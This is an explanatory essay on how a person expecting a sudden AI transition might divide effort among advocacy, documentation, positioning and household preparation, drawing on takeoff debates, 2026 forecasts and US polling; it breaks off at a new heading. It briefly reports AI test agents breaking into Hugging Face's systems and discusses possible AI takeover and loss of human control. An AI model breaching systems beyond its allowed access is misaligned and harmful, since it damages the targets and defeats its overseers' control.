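# Advocacy or personal positioning: how individuals who expect a sudden AI transition can decide what to do

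## The decision and the beliefs behind it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes civilisation on a large scale, for example by making half the workforce unemployable or by doubling the rate of technological progress. Some people expect it to arrive abruptly within a few years and see little sign that the public is preparing. No forecast will settle how a person who believes all this should divide her limited free time and money among warning others, recording what is happening, preparing to be useful later, and looking after her own household.

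Suppose a hospital pharmacist in her thirties expects a sudden AI transition. She has ten free hours a week and enough savings to cover seven months of expenses, and she knows nobody in government or at an AI company. She can take four kinds of action. Advocacy means trying to change what other people believe or do about AI now, in public or in private, for example by writing to a legislator or talking with a colleague over lunch. Documentation means making a dated, checkable record of evidence, forecasts, warnings or plans for people who will need it later. Positioning means acquiring skills, roles, relationships or funds in order to be useful to others during or after the transition. Personal preparation means protecting herself and her household, for example by building savings, looking after her health and storing emergency supplies.

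One act can fall under two of these headings. If she publishes an article urging her professional body to plan for AI failures in dispensing, and includes dated predictions, the article is advocacy now and can also serve as documentation in five years. Seven months of savings protect her household and would also let her take a badly paid post in a public agency at short notice, which is positioning. A seat on her hospital's software committee is positioning too, and it would let her advocate at every meeting. Such overlaps are worth looking for because she has little time. But an act that serves two purposes may serve one of them badly. If she writes the article to persuade, she will tend to leave out the hedges that would make it a trustworthy record.

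To judge what an act is worth, a person needs to separate the probability of a scenario from her leverage in it, which is the good a given effort would do if the scenario came true. She may think a month-long failure of hospital computer systems is quite unlikely, but recognize that her knowledge of how to run a pharmacy on paper would matter enormously if it happened.

### Near, sudden and unanswered

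The acute form of her problem depends on three beliefs: that the change is near, that it will be sudden, and that the public will not respond in time. People tend to hold these beliefs together, but each is a separate claim with its own evidence, and a plan that suits all three can be a poor one if any of them is false.

Nearness is a claim about timelines, which are probability distributions over the date when transformative AI arrives. "Near" means that a good deal of the probability falls in the next few years, though some always falls later. If the pharmacist drops this belief and keeps the other two, she has more time to prepare but no more warning. Slow investments then become worthwhile, such as a second degree, a move into public health administration, or a professional association that she builds up over a decade. Emergency supplies that she buys this year will expire before the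 transition happens.

If she instead drops the belief that the change will be sudden, she can expect it to come in stages. Software takes over some of her tasks before it takes over her job, and small accidents come before large ones. Some of those accidents may open a policy window, a short period, often after a crisis, when governments will consider proposals they used to ignore. She can then put off some decisions until she knows more, and a proposal prepared in advance becomes more valuable. She may still have little time, because a gradual change can also be near.

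The belief about the public is harder to interpret, because a person can hold it for two different reasons. If she thinks the public is quiet because few people have heard the case, each new advocate is valuable. If she thinks people have heard enough and will not act whatever anyone tells them, advocacy is close to useless, and her hours should go to positioning and to her household. If the pharmacist instead expects a strong public response, she adds little by raising general alarm, since many others will be doing the same. There will be a greater need for people with the particular skills to fill the posts that a worried government creates.

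Her decision also depends on all three beliefs being true. If she gave each a probability of 60% and they were independent, the probability of all three would be about 22%. They are probably not independent, since a sudden change gives the public less to respond to, so the probability would be somewhat higher. Still, someone who thinks each belief is more likely than not can end up planning for a world she considers unlikely. This may be reasonable if she would have a lot of leverage in that world, but she should be aware that she is doing it.

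### What would count as a jump

"Sudden" can mean a discontinuity, a single jump in capability or effect that puts the world many years ahead of its earlier trend. It can also mean very fast but steady growth, or that the public notices late what specialists have watched for years.

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, measures a discontinuity by how many years early the progress came. The gain since the last data point is divided by the past yearly rate of progress, and the years that went by are subtracted. If a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, a new record of 800 represents a hundred years of progress in five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of ten to a hundred years "moderate" and anything above that "large". It adds "robust"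 when the old trend was clear enough that the new point plainly lies outside it.

The size of a jump depends on the curve one expected. A quantity that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, but this is no discontinuity if it has been doubling at that rate for some time. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the past trend in warship size if that trend is extended exponentially. But warships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity at a finite date, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. Two people can therefore agree on all the data about AI and disagree about whether it has jumped, because they extrapolated the earlier data differently.

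AI Impacts looked at 38 trends in 21 areas, from bridge spans to superconductors. It found 88 jumps of ten or more years of progress, produced by 63 distinct events, and judged ten of those events to be both large and robust. Nuclear weapons are the standard case. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that explosives went from about half the strength of TNT to about twice its strength over a thousand years, and that the first atomic bombs were then roughly 4,500 times as strong as TNT. Other events on the list include the first transatlantic telegraph, the first non-stop transatlantic flight and the intercontinental missile. Penicillin is not on the list because deaths from syphilis in the United States fell without any jump of ten years or more.

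Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one large, robust discontinuity. This is not the chance that AI will jump, because the researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps and the figure covers long stretches of history. They treat it as a loose upper bound. In any given year, the average trend had about one chance in a thousand of such a jump. Although rare, these jumps accounted for about 14% of all the progress in the trends. Only two of the trends concerned AI (chess programs and image recognition), and neither showed a jump of ten years, though Grace notes that two is a small sample.

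Her observation that jumps tend to come with a lasting change of pace seems more useful to a planner than the counts. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in growth rate at some point, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress, rather than a one-off shock that people can take their time adjusting to.

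Grace also observes that steady progress can produce a sudden jump when it crosses a threshold. Aeroplanes improved year by year from 1903, but none had the range to cross the Atlantic until 1919, when the record for crossing speed jumped to reflect sixteen years of improvement at once. The missile case is similar, and Grace notes that someone who compared rocket speeds with aeroplane speeds over time could have predicted the jump. A careful observer may therefore see a discontinuity coming from the smooth trends underneath it, even when the measure that will jump shows no sign of it.

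A transition can also seem sudden because people recognize it late. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* illustrates this by splitting the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it does not. If, to use invented numbers, the AI part starts at 0.1% of output and triples every year while the rest stays constant, it adds 0.2% to total output in the first year, 0.6% in the second, about 5% in the fourth and about 39% in the sixth. The AI part grows at the same rate throughout, yet anyone who looked only at the whole economy would say that something happened in year five. This is the most favorable form of suddenness for the pharmacist, because the evidence exists early and she can collect it, date it and show it to people. Before a true jump in capability, there may be no such evidence.

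### Gradual and abrupt takeoff

Takeoff is the period between roughly human-level AI and AI far beyond it. AI Impacts summarizes the scale from philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*: a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, proposed an economic test instead. He calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% in ordinary times, so even a "slow" takeoff by this test would involve upheaval.

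In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of abrupt takeoff, responds passage by passage to an essay by Christiano on this question. Christiano mainly argues that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that would already transform the world almost as much. He bases this on the incentive to invest. If a project can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier somebody would have found it worthwhile to raise half as much for an AI that only earned enormous profits.

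The human species is the obvious counterexample to smooth progress. Chimpanzees share most of humans' biological equipment but have had far less impact than that similarity would suggest. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting for usefulness, whereas AI developers will be, and that quantities people deliberately try to increase tend to rise smoothly.

Yudkowsky denies that 95% of a technology must produce even 10% of its effect. He argues that no cryptocurrency with nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas appeared a year earlier and handled a tenth as many transactions. He also points to nuclear reactors, where the reaction dies out if each fission sets off an average of 0.999 further fissions, but grows until something stops it if the average is 1.001. Over ten thousand generations, activity falls to about 1/22,000 of its starting level in the first case and grows about 22,000-fold in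 the second. If AI systems that improve AI systems behave like this, a very small difference in ability could separate a useful tool from an intelligence explosion. He also expects regulation and slow adoption to keep AI's economic effect modest until some AI can act without anyone's permission. In that case, growth in world output would not provide a warning.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about whether there is a threshold of this kind on the way to very capable AI, and whether weaker systems will reshape the economy before anyone crosses it. There is some historical evidence for both views. Grace found that jumps were more common in incidental features of a technology than in measures of its main performance, as Christiano's argument would predict. Product features such as the size of ships had 4.6 discontinuities per trend, compared with 0.7 for everything else she looked at. The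 atomic bomb and the transatlantic flight support Yudkowsky, because both crossed thresholds and people were trying very hard to achieve both. His argument establishes that smooth inputs can produce abrupt outputs, but evidence from one species and a few inventions leaves much uncertainty about whether they will do so with AI.

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a bet that would separate their views and found only a small one. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records that Christiano gave under 8% to an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad between 2022 and 2025, while Yudkowsky gave over 16%. In July 2025 OpenAI announced a gold-level result. Some readers thought it was close to a win for Yudkowsky but fell short of the bet's exact terms, and a betting market on the question rose to 93%. By the bettors' own scoring, a win for Yudkowsky is worth one bit, so an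 observer who had trusted them equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. Christiano said that neither had thought hard about the question and that a smaller adjustment would be reasonable. The bet tested how soon one skill would arrive, so it is evidence more about timelines than about takeoff.

The practical difference between the two positions has since shrunk. The newsletter writer Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano, the best-known defender of gradual takeoff, said in November 2026 that the world was on pace for very rapid progress very soon, with a takeover by AI systems possible within six to twelve months. Christiano also called for a pause. The pharmacist should therefore not assume that a gradual takeoff would come later.

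### How soon

Forecasters give different dates partly because they are forecasting different events. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published a scenario called *AI 2027* in 2025, forecasts when AI companies will reach certain milestones internally. Its "automated coder" is an AI good enough that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Its "superhuman AI researcher" is an AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human research team in the world working without AI. Both milestones would come before transformative AI, perhaps shortly before.

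*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) set a far more demanding standard, requiring an AI to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute put the question to a panel of experts and to superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting contests. Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' predictions, has separate questions on a "weakly general" and a "general" AI system, each with its own list of tests.

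| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Zvi | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% in 2027, "but not so far under" |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | General AI | October 2032 |
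| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI above top professionals | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI above top professionals | 2050, if before 2100 |

The last two rows come with caveats. The experts' middle date of 2050 assumes that such an AI arrives before 2100, and they gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by then that it exists. Without that assumption, the middle date is later. The expert survey and the Metaculus figures also predate the evidence that led the AI Futures forecasters to revise their forecasts in November.

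Those forecasters change their dates considerably. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's middle date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. In August he still gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November everyone in the group thought it would probably come in 2027. They share a model and a workplace, so this is closer to one opinion than to several. A plan that made sense only on the January forecast would have lost more than a year of its available time by the autumn, which is some reason not to make plans that depend on a particular year. The philosopher Toby Ord argues for very broad timelines for related reasons.

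Some of the movement in forecasts comes from changes in method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede two large weaknesses in their older approach, which extrapolated the length of task that AI can complete: nobody knows what length corresponds to a fully automated coder, and people disagree strongly about how the trend will bend. They now prefer to start from how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, where 1 means no speed-up. They estimate how long the excess over 1 takes to double, then extend that trend. If programmers now work 1.5 times as fast and full automation corresponds to 5 times, the excess must grow from 0.5 to 4, which takes three doublings. If the true speed-up today is only 1.25, it takes four. A modest error like this, which is easy to make in a survey of engineers, therefore shifts the forecast by a whole doubling time.

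An estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, changed minds in November. Lifland and colleagues report METR's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is running at about twice its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration is due to AI. They calculate that this puts the AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and it calls the 80% a guess. These are informed estimates from people with good access, but they are far from measurements.

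Mathematics has supplied more spectacular evidence. In late November, Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics for well over a century, and that Anthropic had cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code to 76,000. That is hard to call ordinary progress. But a computer can check such a proof line by line, and few tasks in a hospital, ministry or business allow similar checking.

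The case against acceleration centres on this gap. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google and finds that, on real work, AI completes much shorter tasks than the forecasts project. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could handle internally at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than either the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's chart implied. Naam attributes the difference to task selection, because benchmark designers need tasks that a machine can mark right or wrong and so leave out the messy ones. The forecasters' own audit also suggests, less strongly, that AI is falling short of the forecasts. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later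 raised this to about 75%.

Both sets of findings could be true. METR looked at Anthropic, while Naam looked at OpenAI and Google and notes that Anthropic has not published comparable data. They also looked at different things. A research team may well work twice as fast with AI assistants that handle many short tasks, even though none of these assistants could carry out a month-long project. A superhuman AI researcher would have to carry out such projects. Naam's data are therefore less relevant to whether research has sped up than to whether the speed-up will lead to AI replacing researchers by 2027, which they give real reason to doubt.

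Other sceptics accept that AI is progressing rapidly but deny that sudden change will follow. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products built on those methods, and the adoption of those products, which happens only as fast as people, firms and laws change. Factory owners waited nearly forty years for the full gains from electric power because they had to rebuild their factories around it. On this view, even a sudden jump in capability would reach the pharmacist slowly, through hospital procurement, liability rules and retraining. She would have time to respond, like anyone else in a changing profession.

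Yudkowsky agrees with much of this, including that bureaucracy and regulation hold back AI's effect on the economy. He disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about whether a sufficiently capable AI would have to be slowed by bureaucracy and regulation at all. They doubt that any system will gain that sort of power over its surroundings, and think that people can keep control by ordinary means such as audits, restricted access and fail-safes. Adoption statistics can't settle this disagreement, because on Yudkowsky's account they would look normal until the end.

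Zvi sensibly concludes from the spread that a plan made now should not need more time than 2027 allows, and should not fail if nothing decisive happens in 2027. Applying this test strictly to each act would rule out a great deal, including most careers, so it works better when applied to everything the pharmacist is doing taken together.

### When influence ends

The dates in the table are not quite the ones she needs, because her window of influence, the time during which her actions can still affect the outcome, may close before transformative AI arrives. Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that for people who work to reduce AI risk, the relevant deadline for a career plan is the day when it becomes too late to change direction, which may come years before any of the usual milestones.

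He gives three examples. In the first, a company has built a superhuman system and still has it contained, but nobody knows how to make it safe, and rivals will release their own before anyone can persuade them not to. In the second, weak AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition to any slowdown has become too strong to overcome. In the third, AI persuasion tools have left public debate so divided that no government can attend to the problem. Only the first resembles a sudden takeoff. In the other two, the chance to act is lost slowly and in full view, so a gradual transition doesn't guarantee enough time.

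A single closing date is also doubtful. Kokotajlo allows that influence may decline over years and may already have begun to. In a discussion of *AI timelines and points of no return*, the proposed point of no return was the moment when governments no longer had the will to switch the systems off, even though people still could in principle. One reader objected that political will comes and goes, so its absence in a given year is hardly a point of no return. The objection seems right about governments, but it is less reassuring for an individual, whose own chances to act may not return when political will does.

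The window for influence also differs by person and kind of action. An engineer at an AI company may keep some influence until very late. The pharmacist's chance to affect national policy may close early, while her chance to keep a hospital running lasts well into the transition and may not begin until then. If she can no longer influence an outcome, advocacy on it serves no purpose, but personal preparation and positioning herself to help the people around her are still useful.

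Suddenness matters here mainly because it affects how much warning a person gets. Anything she starts in response to a sign has to be finished before it is too late to help. She can buy bottled water in a day and write to a legislator in an evening, but changing jobs may take six months and passing a new law several years. If AI advances gradually and people notice, the signs come early and even slow responses may finish in time. If it advances gradually but most people notice late, she may have years of warning that her neighbours lack, though she will spend part of that time unable to convince anyone. If capability truly jumps, there is almost no warning, so she has to begin any slow action before there is proof, with a real chance of preparing for something that never comes.

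Institutions sometimes move fast once they have seen a capability at work. In early December 2026, Zvi reported in *AI #197* that US security agencies and eight large technology firms were urging a rapid change to new forms of encryption after recent advances in code-breaking. Yudkowsky is less hopeful about the effects of visible crises in general. He observes that governments reacted to the Covid pandemic in their own way, and that many of the measures people like him thought obvious were never considered. Even a warning that everyone accepts may not create an opening for the policy proposal the pharmacist has ready.

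## Whether the public is unresponsive

People who fear a sudden AI transition often complain that nobody is listening. That complaint could fit any of four situations: the public hasn't heard the warning, has heard it and disagrees, is worried but does nothing, or is voting, protesting and writing letters while policy doesn't change.

If people have not heard the warning, the pharmacist should explain the problem plainly to as many as she can reach. If they have heard it and disagree, repeating it will achieve little, so she has to find out their reasons and answer them. Some of those reasons may be good. A colleague who has watched three hospital software projects finish years late knows something about how quickly institutions adopt technology, and the pharmacist should take that into account in her own forecast.

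If people are worried but inactive, she gains nothing by worrying them further. They need something specific to do and people to do it with, such as a public consultation with a closing date and two colleagues who will also respond. If they are already acting and policy does not change, another thousand supporters may not help much. She would have to find out who is blocking the change, and whether they object to it or lack a workable proposal.

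One person can be in several of these situations at once. A nurse may worry that AI will take jobs, be unaware of the argument for an abrupt takeoff, and doubt that much will happen by 2028. Poll results therefore depend on exactly what pollsters ask.

### What people say about AI

The best recent evidence is American. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that recruit people at random. It excludes the many polls that anyone can sign up to answer. Such polls can be very inaccurate. One found that 20% of Americans under 30 thought the Holocaust was a myth, but the figure was 3% when the Pew Research Center asked its randomly recruited panel the same question.

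In all five surveys, more people took a negative view of AI than a positive one. The table shows three of these surveys and a September poll by the AP-NORC Center (2026), with results from the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

| Pollster and dates (2026) | Adults | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, 19–23 March | 1,397 | Will AI do more harm or more good in your day-to-day life? | 55% harm, 34% good |
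| Pew, 22–28 June | 3,488 | How does the increased use of AI in daily life make you feel? | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned, 37% in between |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Ipsos, 9–13 October | 2,545 | Is AI good or bad for society? | 57% bad, 42% good |

The wording affects the positive answers much more than the negative ones. When Pew offered a middle answer, only 9% chose the favourable one, the same share as in a Gallup survey of 3,270 adults in May, while 42% of Ipsos respondents called AI good. More than half of respondents gave a negative answer in both the Pew and the Ipsos surveys. The questions differ, so this is only suggestive, but many people who call AI good when they have to choose seem to hold that opinion weakly.

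The public also worries about catastrophe. In September Quinnipiac asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. The words "could potentially" make it easy to say yes, since they apply to a great many things. Ipsos asked a stricter question in October, about how large various risks were. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, compared with 65% for the loss of many jobs and 73% for AI hacking into secure systems. A third of adults is still a surprisingly large share for a claim that few people outside specialist circles took seriously a decade ago.

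The public therefore seems to have heard that AI might be dangerous, but a substantial minority disagrees. Its size depends on the question: 25% told Quinnipiac that they had little or no concern about human survival, 35% told AP-NORC that AI's pace was about right or too slow, and 42% told Ipsos that AI was good for society. Republicans, the voters on whom the present administration most depends, are more likely to belong to this minority. About half of them think AI is developing too fast, compared with about three-quarters of Democrats. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar gap in September, when 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious.

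None of these questions is about when AI will transform people's lives, or whether it will do so suddenly. The public shares the pharmacist's fear but may not share her expectation that the change is near. Many people also seem to expect the harm to fall on somebody else. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that, in a Gallup survey, 27% of workers worried that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. That is still far below the 65% of adults who told Ipsos that AI was likely to eliminate many jobs. In the same Ipsos survey, half said that AI was good for them personally. Someone who expects AI to hurt other people at some unspecified date can be sincerely concerned and still see no reason to act this month.

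### How AI ranks among other concerns

People can easily tell a pollster that they are concerned about AI, but politicians want to know whether the concern will affect anyone's vote. AI scores much lower on that measure. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their choice in November's congressional elections. AI ranked eleventh of sixteen issues, and the economy ranked first with 84%. The figures come from a Pew survey of 28 September to 4 October that included 3,917 registered voters. The same survey supplied the data for Hartig's *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (2026).

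Even 44% probably overstates AI's weight, because voters could call as many issues very important as they liked. In July, Pew had asked voters to name the one issue they most wanted to hear their local candidates discuss, in their own words. Pew Research Center's *Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms* (2026) lists every answer given by at least 4% of voters. Economic matters account for 29%, government ethics and reform for 9% and immigration for 7%, and AI is not on the list. So a large minority of voters cares about AI when somebody mentions it, but very few bring it up themselves. The pattern was the same on election day. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten named the state of democracy.

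Data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs, are an exception. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports from exit polls that they were a major factor for over half of voters, and that large majorities opposed having one built in their community. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, both made data centres central to their campaigns. CBS polling earlier in the year traced the opposition to worries about the environment and local resources. But voters who expected AI to do more harm than good also tended to oppose a local data centre, so fear of the technology probably plays some part.

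In the April edition of Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a survey of senior congressional staff, only 6% expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues, while 93% named inflation and the cost of living. The staff were right that inflation would matter more, but they may have underestimated how strongly people would feel about a data centre being built nearby.

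### What governments have done

American opinion about what should happen with AI is unusually one-sided. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Asked about pace, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

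The federal government did far less than this in 2026. In September, President Trump met the heads of several technology companies at the White House and announced that they had signed a voluntary "constitution" to police themselves. Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax" and opposes slowing its development because he thinks China would gain an advantage. As of October, members of Congress were still considering what, if anything, to do.

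Some states have gone further. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. California passed the law in 2025, so it cannot be a response to events in 2026. In December 2025, Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his administration's policy.

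Federal policy is therefore well behind majority opinion, but this is weaker evidence that the government is unresponsive than it might seem, because so far the majority has had no obvious way to punish politicians for ignoring it. About four in ten Americans told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party on AI, and the Pew Research Center had found in July that 51% agreed with neither party's policies on it. If voters think both parties are equally bad on an issue, neither loses much by neglecting it. That could change quickly if one party made AI one of its main issues. It is also too early to say whether the vote on data centres will affect policy, because the politicians elected in November do not take office until January 2027.

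Governments can move faster when the threat is specific and they know the remedy. The security agencies urging companies in December to change their encryption had a specific threat and a known remedy. Almost everyone wants to keep AI under human control, but officials would still have to decide which systems to restrict and how to check them.

The pharmacist is right that most people are doing very little about AI, but she would be wrong to blame this on ignorance or indifference. Most American adults are worried but inactive. A smaller number are taking action, mostly against data centres, and it is not yet clear whether national policymakers will respond to them.

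### Why worried people stay still

One explanation comes from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They invited male students at Columbia University to discuss the problems of city life, but first had them fill in a questionnaire in a small waiting room. Smoke then came in through a vent. The experimenters watched through one-way glass for up to six minutes, by which time it was hard to see across the room, and recorded whether anybody left to report the smoke.

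Of 24 students who waited alone, 18 (75%) reported the smoke. Ten others each waited with two actors who had been told to ignore it, and only one reported it. Latané and Darley also ran eight groups of three genuine participants, and someone reported the smoke in only three of these groups (38%). If each member of a trio had been as likely to report it as a student alone, the chance of at least one report would have been 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%.

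Afterwards, the students who had stayed in their seats said they had noticed the smoke but decided it was not a fire. Some thought it was steam, or vapour from the air conditioning. Latané and Darley concluded that each student had tried to look calm while checking how the others were reacting, and had taken their calm as evidence that nothing was wrong.

Much the same could happen in a hospital canteen. A pharmacist, a nurse and a ward manager might each tell a pollster that they are very concerned about AI. But at lunch, each sees two sensible colleagues discussing their holidays and concludes that the matter can't be urgent.

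The comparison is limited because the groups were small, all the participants were young men, and they had only a few minutes to interpret an ambiguous sign. A 2011 review of later bystander experiments by Fischer and colleagues found that people hold each other back less when an emergency is plainly dangerous. Most Americans have already decided that AI is dangerous, so their neighbours' calm is more likely to affect how soon they think they need to act than whether they see a danger.

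The students at least had an obvious thing to do, which was to open the door and tell someone. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who expects self-driving trucks to take his job, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". This is a fair description of his position. People who worry about the climate can recycle or take the train. Even if this achieves little, it lets them act on their concern and show it to others. People who worry about AI have no equivalent habit to adopt.

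This may be why opposition has gathered around data centres. A proposed data centre has an address, a planning meeting and an official who must vote on it. Advocates can learn from this how much a concrete request matters. The risk is that a local win may have no effect on how safely anyone develops AI, because a company that cannot build in one county may build in the next.

People also distrust those who are warning them. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and some of the most prominent calls for a slowdown come from those leaders. Listeners may reasonably suspect that an executive who calls his own product dangerous is advertising its power or hoping for rules that will burden his competitors. Politicians have little more credibility, since 67% of adults disapprove of Trump's handling of AI and many trust neither party. Distrust makes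 people slow to act on any particular person's advice, though it doesn't make them less willing to see companies regulated and may well increase their support for independent standards. The pharmacist has nothing to sell and her colleagues know her, which should help, but experiments on changing minds are needed to show how much.

### How a quiet public can shift

The economist Timur Kuran's model of hidden preferences explains how a population can be quiet one month and in open revolt the next. *Now Out of Never* (1991) applies it to the fall of the communist governments of Eastern Europe. In the model, each person has a private opinion and a public one. Speaking out is risky, but less so when many others are doing it. Staying silent means pretending, which is uncomfortable. A person speaks out once enough others have spoken out to make the risk smaller than the discomfort, and the number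 of others she needs is her threshold.

Suppose two hospital wards each have ten workers, and all of them privately think the hospital's new AI prescribing system needs a paper backup. A worker with a threshold of 2 will complain once two colleagues have. The thresholds below are adapted from an example of Kuran's.

| Ward | Thresholds of the ten workers | Complaining at first | Complaining after one worker's threshold falls from 2 to 1 |
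|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 1 | 9 |
| B | 0, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 1 | 2 |

At first, only the worker with a threshold of 0 complains in either ward, because everyone else needs at least two others to complain first. Then the system makes a frightening error, which lowers one worker's threshold in each ward from 2 to 1. In Ward A, she joins the first complainer, and the two of them are enough for the remaining worker with a threshold of 2. Those three are enough for the worker with a threshold of 3, and so on until nine are complaining. The tenth needs ten others and never joins. In Ward B, the worker whose threshold fell also speaks up, but the next two people each need three others and have only two, so no one else joins.

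Nobody could have told the wards apart beforehand. Each had one complainer and nine silent workers, and an anonymous survey would have found unanimous support for a paper backup in both. The only difference was that one worker in Ward B needed three companions instead of two before she would complain, and she may not have known this about herself. Real revolutions seem equally hard to foresee. Kuran cites a survey of East Germans a few months after the Berlin Wall opened, in which 76% said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise and only 5% said they had expected it.

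The model needs some adjustment to fit AI. East Germans concealed their opinions, whereas Americans freely tell pollsters that AI worries them. Polls cannot measure how many other people would have to act before each person did. Most people also risk little by speaking out, perhaps a wasted evening or a reputation for being odd. The model fits better for people who risk more, such as an employee of an AI company or a politician who would have to contradict a president of his own party.

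The theory itself also has a weakness, which is that it can fit almost any outcome because we can observe thresholds only after people have acted. If the public stays quiet, we can always conclude that its thresholds were high. Kuran gives good reasons not to treat silence as permanent, but no way to estimate the chance that it will end this year. The model also doesn't imply that a sudden movement would demand anything sensible.

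### Whether the incidents of 2026 caused a shift

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and public warnings about rogue agents followed. These events could plausibly have changed public opinion suddenly, but Quinnipiac asked the same question before and after, and the answers give no sign of a sudden change. In March, 55% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and in September 53% did. The share who expected more good than harm was 34% both times. The question was about daily life, though, so it could have missed a new fear of rogue agents.

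YouGov did report in September that concern was rising quickly, although it polls people who volunteer for its panel, and Roser excluded surveys of that kind. The rise is clear over a longer period. In November 2021, Pew found about two Americans who were more concerned than excited for each one who was more excited than concerned. By June 2026, it found more than five. That increase came before the July incident, so most of the overall change must have other causes.

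Kuran's model is about what people do in public, so stable opinion does not rule out the kind of shift he described. Some prominent people did become bolder, and by October the leaders of companies that build the most advanced systems were openly calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Data centres became a major election issue, but CBS had found opposition to them earlier in the year, and voters still put the economy and democracy first. The incidents may have made it easier for a few executives to speak out, but there is little evidence that they drew in the wider public.

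If such a shift comes, polls about concern may be a poor way to detect it, because concern is already high. The pharmacist would do better to watch for public acts that put the people who take them at some risk. Her professional body might take a position that annoys its members' employers, or a senator might break with the president over AI. At work, the first sign might be a cautious colleague raising the subject unprompted in a meeting.

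## What one person's advocacy can change

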